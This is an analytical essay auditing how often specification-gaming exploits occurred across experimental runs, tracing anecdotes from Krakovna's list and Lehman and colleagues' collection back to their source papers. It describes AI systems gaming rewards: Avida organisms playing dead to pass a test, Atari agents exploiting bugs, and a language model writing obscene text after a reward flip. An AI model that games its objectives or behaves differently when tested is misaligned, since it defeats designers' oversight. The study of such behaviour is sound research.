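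The cooperation genes are an even better example, because the whole argument depended on repeated runs. In *Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation*, Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic (2013) wanted to know why populations that behaved almost identically had different fates. They started several replicates from each of many evolved cooperators and used an analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ more than expected from the variation within them. The groups did differ, so some ancestors were intrinsically better at resisting cheats.

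But the step-counting organism doesn't fit. Grabowski and colleagues designed their experiments to study how organisms evolve to use memory, and used navigation only as the setting. Nothing in the experiment directly rewarded counting steps, and they call its appearance "a complete surprise". They could report how rare it was because they had run a set of populations for another purpose.

Lehman and colleagues write that Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici began their work on light-seeking robots by asking whether evolution would find a particular steering method, known from a book by Valentino Braitenberg. A count of runs would be a natural part of the answer, but the anecdote reports only that some robots reversed into the light and others spun their way to it. It doesn't give the number of runs that ended each way. It does give a reason to expect spinning, since a huge range of genetic settings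 produces it, while the method from the book needs a delicate balance.

In the anecdote about doubled genomes in Avida, reviewers of a paper noticed that the data fell into two clumps, so the researchers must have had a fair number of populations to look at. But this anecdote, too, leaves out the size of each group.

A looser version of the explanation fits better. Ten of the 32 stories come from research on evolution itself, rather than from attempts to build a robot, repair a program or make art. Replicate populations are a normal part of such research, whatever the exact question.

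| Purpose of the experiment | Exploit stories with run information | Other stories with run information |
|---|---|---|
| Studying evolution | 0 of 2 | 5 of 8 |
| Anything else | 2 of 14 | 0 of 8 |

Five of the ten stories from evolution research give some information about runs, compared with 2 of the other 22. If the seven stories with run information were distributed at random among all 32, at least five would fall in the evolution group only about 2 percent of the time. That figure makes the explanation look stronger than it is, because the stories were sorted by purpose after they were coded, and a few cases were debatable. Tierra, for instance, counts as evolution research, but Ray was hoping to see an interesting world develop and had no frequency to measure.

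The top left cell is the smallest, with only two stories, the organisms that played dead and the neural networks that ignored what they were eating. Charles Ofria found the first in Avida, the same system that produced the EQU result, while studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. The second came from a study of why learning a new task can erase an old one. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that reversed their last response. In both cases the exploit interfered with what the researchers were trying to study, and they changed the setup to remove it. That may be why neither anecdote includes a count, but two stories are too few to tell.

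### What "fact-checked" covers

In their abstract, Lehman and colleagues call the article a "fact-checked collection" of first-hand accounts. They worried that stories circulating by word of mouth could easily become distorted, and one aim stated in the preprint was "to collect and validate the true stories from the original scientists". The introduction describes the call for anecdotes, the selection and the offer of co-authorship, but no separate checking step. The main safeguard seems to be that people who were there put their names to the stories.

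This is good evidence that the events happened, and several stories also link to videos. The evidence is weaker for Thompson's chip, a story that others retell, and for the detail that some robots hid food by parking behind it, for which the article cites a personal communication. The checking doesn't show how often the events happened within an experiment, because the anecdotes contain almost no claims about frequency to check. Readers can't tell, for example, whether Sims's creatures fell over in every run.

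Lehman and colleagues conclude that the diversity and abundance of their examples suggest that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception" across the field. Fact-checking each story can't confirm this, because the frequency also depends on how many experiments produced no story. Their conclusion is an expert judgement. It may well be right, and many of them had decades of experience to draw on.

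Even first-hand accounts lose detail. In the anecdote, the step-counting organism gets a perfect score by stopping exactly at the end of the trail. But Grabowski and colleagues, all five of whom also co-authored the collection, reported that it counted steps only on paths with right turns, where it turned around at a set distance and went back the way it had come. On paths with left turns, it walked one cell off the end, as the researchers had expected a good organism to do. The anecdote's "one run" does match their original paper.

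## Why the counts were left out

Neither collection explains why its entries lack full counts. Lehman and colleagues explain why stories like theirs rarely get into academic papers, and Krakovna has described the purpose of the list and the work that went into it. Using either account to explain a missing count requires an inference, though sometimes a fairly safe one.

### The stated reasons, and how each could remove a count

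According to Lehman and colleagues, experienced researchers in digital evolution all know about such surprises but leave them out of the academic literature. They give three main reasons. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists keep subjective experience out of their papers. The surprising events often had nothing to do with the research question, or hindered it. And authors by convention report their final successful experiments as if they had run no others, partly because reviewers often punish those who break this convention. According to the abstract, researchers also fix the bugs, refocus the experiments and collapse one-off surprises into "a single data point".

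These habits explain why papers leave out whole stories. Lehman and colleagues don't apply this explanation to the number of runs, but the same habits could also lead researchers to omit the count from the stories they do publish.

The counts may have been left out because surprise is subjective and fades with repetition. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, and experimenters soon come to expect an exploit that recurs. If creatures fall over in the first, fourth and seventh of ten runs, the first fall becomes the story, and by the fourth run falling is a nuisance that nobody writes down. The researcher later remembers the moment of discovery but not the number of runs. This explanation is an inference, and nothing in the collection tests it directly.

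There is better evidence that counts are left out when an event is incidental to the research question. A Discover magazine article on Avida (2005) covered both a planned result and an accidental one. The planned experiment tested how the logical function EQU evolves. The Avida team ran it 50 times, and EQU appeared in 23 of the trials. It appeared in every trial when they limited the supply of numbers that the organisms fed on, and in none when they stopped rewarding simpler functions. Later in the article, Charles Ofria describes the accidental result, organisms that evolved to play dead, but the article doesn't give the number of runs. Both results came from the same software and laboratory, and the same reporter covered them. The reporter may have left out a number that Ofria gave, but the collection by Lehman and colleagues, which Ofria co-authored, doesn't give one for this anecdote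 either.

The pattern has exceptions, such as the step-counting organism, whose discoverers happened to have run 50 populations for another purpose. An oddity can also become a research question, sometimes by luck. Antoine Frénoy was a master's student when the overlapping cooperation genes appeared, and he thought they were an uninteresting artefact of the software until colleagues at a lab meeting pointed out that overlapping genes also exist in nature. If nobody had spoken up, the result might have remained an odd observation with no published numbers. Carole Knibbe, who worked with the same software, likewise thought a link between genome size and mutation rate was trivial until a chance conversation with the bioinformatician Laurent Duret.

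By convention, papers report only the final experiments. This probably removes many counts, because exploits tend to turn up early, before the researcher has corrected the objective. The count that is published can also be misleading. Suppose a team does 5 runs with a faulty fitness function, corrects it and does 30 more. The paper reports only the 30 later runs, none of which could have shown the exploit, so readers can't use that number as the denominator and have no way to find the correct one, 5. The wall-climbing wiggle in NERO evolved in this early phase, while the team was still developing the game, before they released the polished version in 2005.

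Patching has a similar effect. Nine of the 16 exploit stories in the collection describe a fix or an attempted fix. Sims, for example, gave each creature time to settle before rewarding any movement. The team with the vibrating soft robots raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step. After such a change, researchers have little reason to rerun the broken version just to learn how often it went wrong. This is also an inference, though a strong one. The rate would still have had some use, because if an exploit appeared in one run in ten, a single clean run after the patch would be weak evidence that the patch had worked.

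But patching can't be the whole explanation. The only two exploit stories with a frequency word, Krcah's towers and the NERO wiggle, are both among the nine with a fix. The other seven have no run information. The Q\*bert story, for example, mentions no patch, and the researchers could presumably have kept training agents on the same game.

A count can also be missing because the experiment ended. The physicists working with William Punch patched their carbon model to stop atoms from occupying the same point, but evolution then produced a solution that broke the laws of physics in another way. The physicists left the collaboration after these two exploits, ending work that might have shown how regularly they appeared.

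The phrase about "a single data point" suggests that strange behaviour can also be lost through averaging. If one population out of 50 does something strange, its score may be averaged with the other 49. The paper then gives the number of runs but doesn't mention the strange behaviour.

### What Krakovna wanted the list to do

When the list had about 50 examples, Krakovna estimated that it had taken around ten hours in total, or about 12 minutes per example. The work was mostly editing and screening, because other people had already found most of the cases.

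None of this required the number of runs. A single run is enough to decide whether a behaviour satisfied the objective but missed its purpose, and 12 minutes would rarely be enough to find a count in a paper's appendix. This explanation is an inference, because Krakovna doesn't mention counts, but it fits the time spent and the stated aims.

Krakovna used the list for outreach and research. The research use was to clarify the difference between reward gaming, in which the designer chose the wrong reward, and reward tampering, in which the agent exploits how the reward is implemented. Krakovna classed the boat race as reward gaming and the blinking platforms in Q\*bert as reward tampering. One clear example of each is enough to draw that distinction, however rarely either occurs.

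The collection is useful for outreach because it answers a common objection. Krakovna found that people who see one example often reply that the designer can just close the loophole. In the boat race, the designer might reward progress along the course instead of hitting targets. Fifty examples make this reply much less convincing, because the loopholes are in scoring rules, collision code, the order of the data and the tests themselves, and closing one leaves the others open. Each can look obvious in hindsight, but someone who knew the system well had missed it. A designer who relied on patches would therefore have to foresee loopholes unlike any reported before.

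This argument is about whether exploits exist and how varied they are, so it doesn't need a rate. If an exploit appeared in one run out of a thousand, the loophole was still there and the designer had still missed it. A rate would also go out of date as algorithms improve. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so an exploit that was rare with the algorithms of 2018 could become the usual result in the same task with a stronger one.

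The 50 loopholes are spread over nearly as many tasks, so there might be only about one per task, in which case 50 patches would be enough. Tasks in which one patch led to another exploit are better evidence for Krakovna's argument. Krcah's towers and the carbon atoms are two such cases. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces a third, which Alex Irpan heard secondhand. A simulated robot hand was supposed to hammer in a nail, but punched it in with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail.

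But repeated patching sometimes works. Ofria's first change to the test environment did not stop the organisms from speeding up their copying, but a later one did. Lehman and colleagues write that changes to the fitness function or the permitted behaviour eventually solved the problem in all the GenProg cases too. These stories support a slightly weaker conclusion, that patching can take several rounds and that designers often learn of each loophole only after a system has used it. That would still be a serious problem for a system that has to work the first time. Run counts would add little to either side of this dispute, because it depends on how many loopholes a task has and whether designers can find them in advance.

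### Claims that need more than existence

Writers who use the collections often claim more than the entries can support. Krakovna and colleagues write that the list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem" and the number of ways an agent can game its objective. The list is good evidence for the number of ways, but the magnitude also depends on how much harm gaming does and how often it happens, and the entries contain almost nothing about how often. They therefore give little support for describing these behaviours as "common", as Krakovna and colleagues do, unless the word only means that many researchers have seen an example. Krakovna and colleagues also expect specification problems to become more challenging as systems improve. Their argument about stronger algorithms gives a reason to expect this, but a growing list can't confirm it, because the list would grow even if the rate of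 gaming stayed the same.

A claim that something hasn't happened also needs a count of runs. In the same look back at the list, Krakovna noted that there were not yet any real examples of an agent taking control of its reward channel, and suggested that the agents of the time probably had too few possible actions. That explanation is sensible, but unless readers know how many runs gave an agent the opportunity, they can't tell whether agents passed it up or never had it.

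Lehman and colleagues write that a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they selected for is "likely the most common way" digital evolution surprises people. Their collection can't support that ranking because it has eight stories in each of its four groups, so the support has to come from their experience.

They do suggest that future work could get better evidence by surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised. The answers would be self-reports, like the anecdotes, and checking them against physiological signals recorded while people worked would probably be expensive. But even a simple survey would have a great advantage over a call for stories, because researchers whose experiments had gone as planned could answer it too.

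However, the survey would give a rate per researcher or per project, not per run, unless it also asked how many runs each project included. It could also undercount exploits. Lehman and colleagues observe that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, and a researcher who expects creatures to fall over will not report surprise when they do. Asking about all exploits, expected or not, would be more useful for estimating how often specification gaming occurs.

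### Copying from list to list

Some counts may also have been lost in copying, though neither collection mentions copying in connection with counts. Krakovna built the list largely from other lists, so a number could have been left out when an entry was copied.

Retelling can change a story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a 2017 article about a neural network that supposedly learned to tell wolves from dogs by looking for snow. In the original study, the researchers had trained this bad classifier on purpose, to see whether people would notice what was wrong with it. The article presented their demonstration as an accident, so its readers wouldn't know that no count from the study could have shown how often such accidents happen.

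An entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to vibrate against it as fast as possible. The entry gives the authors as "Ng et al, 1999" and credits Branwen. Branwen's page has almost the same sentence, but attributes the story to David Andre and Astro Teller, as relayed by Ng and co-workers. The list thus dropped the names of the two people who could best say how often the robot vibrated.

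In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) describe a team of simulated players that they evolved for the RoboCup-98 soccer competition. The fitness function gave small rewards for getting near the ball and kicking it, so a player could conceivably have learned to vibrate against the ball. But the paper doesn't mention vibrating or give the number of evolutionary runs. It does report that the finished team had one win, one loss and one draw, and that 17 teams placed above it.

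Andre and Teller ranked the parts of the score so that each outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Once a team could score goals, touching the ball made almost no difference to its fitness, and vibrating would have been pointless. They may have chosen this scheme after an earlier one failed, in which case the paper would be a good example of reporting only the final experiment. They also write that evolution was "remarkably slow" to learn to run to the ball and kick it from basic commands alone, which suggests earlier attempts, but they don't say how many. The vibrating robot could equally have come from another project, though, and nothing in the paper connects it to this one.

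The story of the organisms that played dead is easier to trace. Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, retold it as a real case of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well under test and differently once it is free. Carl Shulman had seen the story in a Chinese social media post and then found it in the collection by Lehman and colleagues. Muehlhauser paraphrased it and quoted the full anecdote underneath. The list's entry follows the paraphrase almost word for word, but replaces Ofria's name with "a researcher".

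| Telling | Ofria's purpose | Second trick, after the test inputs changed | Final fix | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discover | To see what happens when organisms can't adapt | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Lehman and colleagues | To separate robustness to mutations from the benefits of performing tasks | Included | Included | Missing |
| Muehlhauser's paraphrase | To limit the replication rate | Included | Missing | Missing |
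| *Specification Gaming Examples* | To limit the replication rate | Included | Missing | Missing |

This story lost its original purpose, its ending and the name of its main witness as it was copied, but the number of runs was already missing from the fullest version. The paraphrase also changed Lehman and colleagues' "50% chance" of passing the test to "some percentage of the time", but the 50% was only an illustration and never referred to runs.

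Both Muehlhauser and the list trace the events to a 2001 paper by Wilke and co-workers, *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*. According to its abstract, the researchers derived 40 pairs of populations from 40 ancestors, and one population in each pair had a mutation rate four times as high as the other's. These pairs were part of the planned comparison of mutation rates, so a coder can't use 40 as the denominator for playing dead. The date is also uncertain. The Discover article, published in 2005, four years after the paper, places Ofria's experiment "not long ago", so the two accounts might describe separate occasions.

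Neither story, then, shows that a count was lost in copying. A count was more likely lost in the entry about the language model that learned to write obscene text. Branwen writes that after the sign of the reward had flipped, "a new run began overnight" while the developers slept. The list credits Branwen for this entry, but it quotes the original paper's explanation of the bug and doesn't mention the run. With Branwen's phrase, the entry might have been coded "numerator only", which no entry in the repository copy is. But Branwen has revised the page over the years, so the phrase may be newer than the list's entry.

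## Recovering counts from the evolutionary papers

A count missing from both collections may still be in the original paper. This audit checked the papers behind five evolutionary stories and recovered one full count. Grabowski and colleagues found step-counting in 1 of their 50 populations, though Lehman and colleagues class that behaviour as a valid solution, not an exploit. The other four stories are on Krakovna's list as specification gaming, but none of their papers gives the number of runs that showed the exploit.

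Three of those four papers give a number of runs, which can mislead a reader more than giving none would. In one of them, and probably in a second, the researchers removed the exploit before they began the runs they counted.

### From the entry to the paper

Tracing an anecdote starts with the column in *Specification Gaming Examples* that lists an original source for each entry. Sometimes that source is only the paper the project eventually produced. For the neural networks that ignored which food they saw, it is *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015), which doesn't mention the exploit. The account of the exploit is in the later collection by Lehman and colleagues, which all three researchers co-authored, so the 2015 paper is needed only for the runs.

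The next task is to find the number of replicates, which is often in a single sentence of the methods section. Researchers use different words for it, so a search for one term can easily miss the sentence. In *Unshackling Evolution*, a paper on soft-bodied robots, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) write that "treatments consist of 35 runs". Grabowski and colleagues write of "experimental populations", and Ellefsen and colleagues use "experiments", "trials" and "repeated 100 times". The figures of 35 and 100 are per treatment, meaning per version of the experiment, and the exploit may have been possible in only some versions. Other papers have no such sentence. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the evolution of one circuit in detail but doesn't give a total number of runs.

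The tracer then looks for a tally of the exploit, which requires somebody to have checked the outcome of every run for it. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, report 20 runs but attribute the exploit only to "some circuits", which could have come from two runs or ten. The tally also depends on which individuals the researchers examined. Ellefsen and colleagues based their analyses on the best network from each run, a common and sensible choice, but a tally made this way would miss an exploit that spread early and then died out.

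Finally, the tracer has to establish whether the exploit arose in the runs the paper reports or in earlier ones the researchers discarded. The paper may mention a fix, or its methods may describe conditions under which the exploit could no longer work. If it does neither, a later recollection may give the order of events. This check comes last because it needs details from the others, but the tracer should finish it before recording any number.

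| Outcome | What the tracer found | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Full count recovered | Both numbers, for runs in which the exploit was possible | *k* and *n* |
| Runs stated, exploit not tallied | *n* without *k* | *n*, with *k* left blank |
| Exploit predates the reported runs | A number of runs, all done after the fix | Neither number, with a note that the published one belongs to later runs |
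| Nothing recoverable | No total number of runs | Neither number, with a note of any single run that the source describes |

### What the five papers contain

| Source | Behaviour | Runs stated | Runs with the behaviour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabowski and colleagues | Counting steps along a trail | 50 | 1 | Full count recovered |
| Bird and Layzell | Picking up radio signals instead of oscillating | 20 | Not given | Runs stated, exploit not tallied |
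| Ellefsen and colleagues | Exploiting the alternation of food and poison | 100 per treatment | Not given | Exploit predates the reported runs |
| Cheney and colleagues | Vibrating through the floor | 35 per treatment | Not given | Exploit predates the reported runs, with a query |
| Thompson | Relying on disconnected parts of a chip | One run described, no total | That run | Nothing recoverable |

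Of the five cases, one has a full count, one has a number of runs but no tally of the exploit, two involve exploits that predate the reported runs, and one has nothing recoverable. Two of these classifications are debatable. The soft robots entry is marked with a query because the order of events is inferred, and another coder might record Thompson's single run as one out of one.

Five papers are too few to estimate how often tracing succeeds, especially as they were simply the ones that the audit had opened.

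### The borrowed denominator

A contributor who added "*n* = 100" to the list's entry on the networks that ignored their food would be giving an accurate number for the wrong runs. The number comes from the paper that the list cites, in which Ellefsen and colleagues repeated each treatment 100 times with different seeds.

The simulated organisms in the paper lived through a series of summers and winters. Each season had its own two nutritious and two poisonous foods, and an organism had to learn which were which by eating them and being rewarded or punished. The organisms' networks could ignore the foods only while food and poison alternated. Lehman and colleagues write that randomising the order solved the problem.

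The paper reports only runs with a random food order. Each organism met all four of the season's foods once a day, and the program shuffled them daily. Ellefsen and colleagues explain that the order may affect learning, but they don't mention that networks had exploited a fixed order. Readers of the methods section would have no reason to suspect this exploit without the anecdote published three years later.

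A short calculation shows how little the trick could have earned in the published runs. On the paper's scale, an organism that eats everything or nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Imagine a network that always treats the next item as the opposite of the last one, and suppose, generously, that it knows what the last item was even when it didn't eat it. Within a day, two of the other three foods are of the opposite kind, so the network is right two-thirds of the time. The first food of a new day has no connection with the last food of the day before, so there it is right half the time. Its average score over the four foods is

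(1/2 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.625

With strict alternation, the same network would score almost 1. In the published runs, the median score was 0.94 when the researchers penalized connections and 0.78 when they didn't, so the typical winner must have done something better than this.

These 100 runs are the wrong denominator, because the shuffling had removed nearly all of the exploit's advantage. Someone who used them anyway might write "1 of 100", treating the anecdote as a single occurrence, or "0 of 100", because the paper mentions no cheating. Either count would make the exploit look very rare. Under the original alternating order, it might have appeared in almost every run, because it needed hardly any connections and so was easy to evolve. A denominator borrowed from runs after a fix will usually make an exploit look too rare, since researchers tend to do fewer runs before a fix than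 after it.

Ellefsen and colleagues counted behaviour by run when their question required it. One of their hypotheses was that a cost on connections would lead networks to evolve a separate module for learning. They found such a module in 31 percent of the runs with the cost and 4 percent of the runs without it, or 31 and 4 runs out of 100. They also briefly mention preliminary runs with other settings, without giving numbers.

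The missing count may still be recoverable. Ellefsen and colleagues put their source code, configuration files and the data from all their experiments in Dryad, a public archive. If "all" includes the runs with alternating food, somebody could count them. Otherwise, somebody could restore the alternating order in the program and start 100 new runs. This would give a new measurement rather than the original count, because the early program may have differed in other ways. For most purposes the new measurement would be more useful, since both numbers would come from known conditions.

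### Ten oscillators and an unknown number of radios

The list's entry on the evolved radio describes a genetic algorithm that had to produce an oscillator "but instead makes a radio", which gives the impression that the experiment failed. However, Bird and Layzell report that 10 of the 20 runs produced successful oscillators, which came within 1 percent of the target frequency and had an output of at least 100 millivolts.

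The algorithm was connecting ten transistors into circuits meant to produce a steady signal at 25 kilohertz. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation gave evolution nothing to select at the start. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Some circuits scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough during the two milliseconds that the equipment measured each circuit.

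Some of the other ten runs may have failed in other ways, for example by producing a circuit that amplified plain noise or oscillated at the wrong frequency, so subtraction doesn't give the number of radios. Bird and Layzell also report that in "many" of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close. This confirmed that the circuits had the very high input impedance that a radio of this kind needs, but it doesn't show that each of them was receiving a signal.

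The paper supports only a range. If the radios were among the final circuits of these 20 runs, between one and ten runs produced them. "Some circuits" is plural, but two circuits could have come from the same population, so the lower limit is one.

Bird and Layzell don't state which runs produced the radios. They describe the radios directly after the 20 runs, under the next heading, and the natural reading is that the radios came from those runs. This also fits their explanation of the exploit, which they attribute to the reward for amplification. Layzell added that reward only after preliminary experiments without it had failed. The radios therefore probably arose under the final scoring method, so the audit doesn't class them as an exploit that predates the reported runs.

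The upper limit of ten also depends on counting only runs that ended with a radio. A radio could have led the population halfway through a run that later ended with a true oscillator, so the limit would be 20 if the count included every run in which a radio ever did well. Anyone making a tally should state which kind of run it counts.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and the paper doesn't give their number either. They met Layzell's objective as written, but a designer who wanted an oscillator that worked in any room might call them exploits too.

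Layzell's 2001 doctoral thesis is the obvious place to look next. Bird and Layzell cite it for a related discovery, that some earlier circuits worked only while connected to the oscilloscope measuring them. A thesis has room to report each run, and a count found there would settle the question without new experiments.

### A gait that looks like the exploit

For the soft robots, a reader could mistake a full count of a different behaviour for a count of the exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe creatures that shrank to a few cells, which made the simulator take larger time steps. Their lowest cells could then sink into the floor between steps, and the simulator's correction pushed them out again, so the creatures vibrated across the ground. Cheney and colleagues mention neither this exploit nor the patch that stopped it. They do chart how often each way of moving evolved, and one category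 is called "Jitter".

Someone tracing the anecdote in a hurry could mistake Jitter robots for the tiny vibrating robots it describes. But a Jitter robot has a long body and moves by bouncing its back section, which often consists mainly of a material that swells and shrinks like muscle. Cheney and colleagues report that Jitter never evolved in the treatment without a penalty, so the mistake would produce a convincing but wrong count of "0 of 35".

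The timing of the fix is less certain here than in the food experiment, where the methods section describes a shuffled order that would have made the trick nearly worthless. The paper on soft robots has no comparable detail, and the anecdote mentions the patch but gives no date. Judging by what researchers normally do, the team probably fixed the simulator before the published runs, since creatures that shook their way through the floor would have been of little use in a paper about lifelike movement.

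In one treatment, Cheney and colleagues penalised robots for their size by multiplying the score by the share of the available space left empty, so a robot that filled 400 of 1,000 cells kept 60 percent of its score. The exploit also needed small bodies, so if the simulator still had the fault, vibrating robots should have been most common in this treatment. The team archived every evolved organism, together with the data and source code. Anyone who searched the treatment's 35 runs for robots with only a few cells could probably resolve the query in the table.

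### One circuit in two to three weeks

Thompson's paper is a case study of a single circuit, the one that needed disconnected parts of its chip to tell two signals apart. The circuit evolved in a population of 50 over about 5,000 generations.

The paper's own figures suggest that the experiment consisted of a single run. Each circuit took about five seconds to test, so the tests alone needed

50 × 5,000 × 5 seconds = 1,250,000 seconds, or about 14.5 days

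Thompson writes that the entire experiment took two to three weeks, which leaves no time for a second run of the same length. The exploit therefore appeared in the experiment's only run.

The audit recorded Thompson's experiment as one described run without a total, as it did Tom Ray's Tierra. Thompson mentions earlier experiments with a different scoring method that "met with failure", but doesn't give their number, and the paper doesn't rule out other attempts with the final method. Recording the result as "1 of 1" could also be defended, but consistency matters more here than adding one count. A coder who preferred "1 of 1" would report two full counts from the five papers.

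Thompson also moved the final population to another corner of the chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7 percent of its fitness, and after 100 more generations the population again contained a perfect circuit. This continued the first run rather than starting an independent one, because the population had already evolved for 5,000 generations. Thompson's analysis of the disconnected cells covers only the circuit in its first position, so readers don't know whether the later circuit also relied on such cells.

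### What one in fifty depends on

The full count from Grabowski and colleagues meets every test in the procedure. Each population started from an ancestor that could only copy itself, so each was a complete run, and the paper states that the other populations evolved different strategies.

Even this count depends on the length of the runs. The successful population evolved for about 11,200 generations, and its organisms first managed both left-turn and right-turn paths around generation 9,625. If Grabowski and colleagues had stopped every run at generation 9,000, the result for the behaviour in the anecdote would have been 0 of 50. With runs twice as long, other populations might have found it too. A recovered count is therefore much more useful when reported with the length of the runs.

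The paper also gives reason to doubt that step-counting was a valid solution. The organisms evolved on only four paths, two with right turns and two with left turns. Both right-turn paths had 127 steps after the third turn, and the organism's counting loop ended after exactly 127 steps. Grabowski and colleagues hadn't planned this regularity, but they think it reasonable to infer a connection between it and the loop's length. When they put the organism on a longer, unfamiliar right-turn path, it walked to the end but failed to reproduce.

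Lehman and colleagues' classification is defensible, because the organism still had to follow the path and keep count, whereas the networks ignored the information they were supposed to learn from. But the case is less clear-cut than their anecdote suggests. A strict coder could argue that the organism exploited a quirk of the test paths, much as the networks exploited the order of their food. If step-counting were coded as an exploit, this would be the audit's only full count for specification gaming.

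### Papers still to trace

The audit did not open six other papers, and they are in none of the totals:

- Karl Sims's 1994 paper on virtual creatures
- Robert Feldt's 1998 paper on evolving different versions of a program
- Peter Krcah's 2008 paper on the evolutionary design of robots
- the 2015 paper by Ecarlat and co-workers on a robot arm that handles objects
- the 2005 paper by Stanley and co-workers on the game NERO
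- the 2008 paper by Salge and co-workers on a strategy game

Any of them may contain a full count. The anecdotes do give some idea of what to check first.

The main concern with the Sims and NERO papers is that any number of runs they give may well come from after the exploit was fixed. Lehman and colleagues say the falling creatures appeared in Sims's initial attempts and the wall-climbing robots during NERO's development. Feldt's paper could have the same problem, because a study of many program versions presumably needed a working simulator. For Krcah's paper, the tracer would need a separate number of runs for each of the two scoring methods.

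The order of events may be reversed for the robot arm. Lehman and colleagues cite the 2015 paper for experiments with a working gripper and describe the disabled gripper as part of a follow-up experiment. The exploit may therefore have come after the published runs, in which case counting those runs would be as wrong as counting runs made after a patch. None of the four outcomes is specific to a later exploit, so if the paper confirms this order, the tracer should record neither number and explain why in the note.

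## Recovering counts from reinforcement-learning papers and informal sources

The audit sorted nine papers about game-playing agents, simulated robots and a language model into the same four outcomes. Three yielded a full count for an exploit on Krakovna's list, though one of these counts is in question. One paper gives the number of runs but not how many showed the exploit, two describe exploits that occurred before the reported runs, and three have yielded nothing so far. The audit has found no counts for the stories that began as posts, comments or videos.

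### Known runs, unknown exploits

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually report how many seeds they used, because results can differ greatly between runs. They then plot the average score across seeds as a single line. If they mention an exploit, they tend to do so in a video, a caption or a sentence about "the agent", so the reader knows how many runs there were (*n*) but not how many showed the exploit (*k*).

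Suppose a task pays 10 points for success and nothing for failure, and a team trains five agents whose average score is 2. One agent may always succeed while the other four always fail, or all five may succeed in one game out of five. A measure of spread would separate the two cases. In the first, the agents' scores are 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which have a standard deviation of 4. In the second, every agent averages 2, and the standard deviation is 0. If each run either succeeds completely or fails completely, the number of successful runs is

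*k* = *n* × average score / score of a successful run

which here gives 5 × 2 / 10 = 1.

Papers show the spread of results in different ways. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard deviation across three runs. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) shows the range from the worst to the best of ten agents as a shaded area. This can show that some agent did badly, but not how many did.

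Scores can reveal an exploit only if it earns a different score from the intended solution. The blinking-platform bug in Q\*bert does, since it is worth close to a million points. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz et al., 2018) lists three average scores for the five-hour version of its main method. Two are below 17,000, and the third is 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The paper also reports that one network scored low in 22 of 30 test games because it failed to trigger the bug. A network that scored about 2,000 in those 22 games and about 980,000 in the other 8 would have almost exactly that average and standard deviation. The three scores probably come from separate training runs. If so, the bug appeared in 1 of 3 runs, and the 22 of 30 counts test games played by a single trained network.

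A coder could also mistake the number of parallel workers for *n*. Popov and colleagues used up to 16, and Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) used 256 in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*. The workers gather experience for one shared network, so even if all 256 found the same trick, they would still count as one run.

### What the nine papers contain

The table below also includes four cases from 2019 papers. *Go-Explore*, by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, describes the treasure-room bug in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, describes a loop in Elevator Action. The hide-and-seek case comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, by Baker and colleagues, and the obscene text generator comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models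 from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler and colleagues. In the table, "so far" marks papers whose appendices still need a full check.

| Source | Exploit | Runs stated | Runs with the exploit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoffet and colleagues | Staying in the treasure room | 100 | 51 | Full count recovered |
| Gulcehre and colleagues | Fooling a wall sensor | 5 | 1 | Full count recovered |
| Chrabaszcz and colleagues | Blinking platforms in Q\*bert | Probably 3 | 1, from the scores | Full count recovered, with a query |
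| Toromanoff and colleagues | Looping in Elevator Action | 2, one per algorithm | Not given | Runs stated, exploit not tallied |
| Popov and colleagues | Flipping a Lego brick | 10 per condition | Not given | Exploit predates the reported runs |
| Ha and Schmidhuber | Extinguishing fireballs | None found so far | Not given | Exploit predates the reported runs, with a query |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Fooling learned rewards in three games | None for the relevant experiment | One example per game | Nothing recoverable |
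| Baker and colleagues | Abusing the physics in hide-and-seek | None found so far | Not given | Nothing recoverable so far |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Obscene text after a reversed reward | None found so far | One model described | Nothing recoverable so far |

The Elevator Action agent found a loop that repeatedly gave it a small reward. Toromanoff and colleagues trained two algorithms on 61 Atari games, with one seed per algorithm for most games. They mention the loop in passing, as one of several that resemble a loop in Bank Heist. They don't say which algorithm produced it, so it must have appeared in one or two of the two runs. They ran so few seeds because training one agent on one game took about a week on one graphics processor.

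Toromanoff and colleagues used five seeds for each algorithm on 14 games. Elevator Action isn't one of them, but Krull is, and they report a very similar loop there. Those ten Krull runs would be better evidence of how regularly agents fall into such loops than the Elevator Action entry on Krakovna's list.

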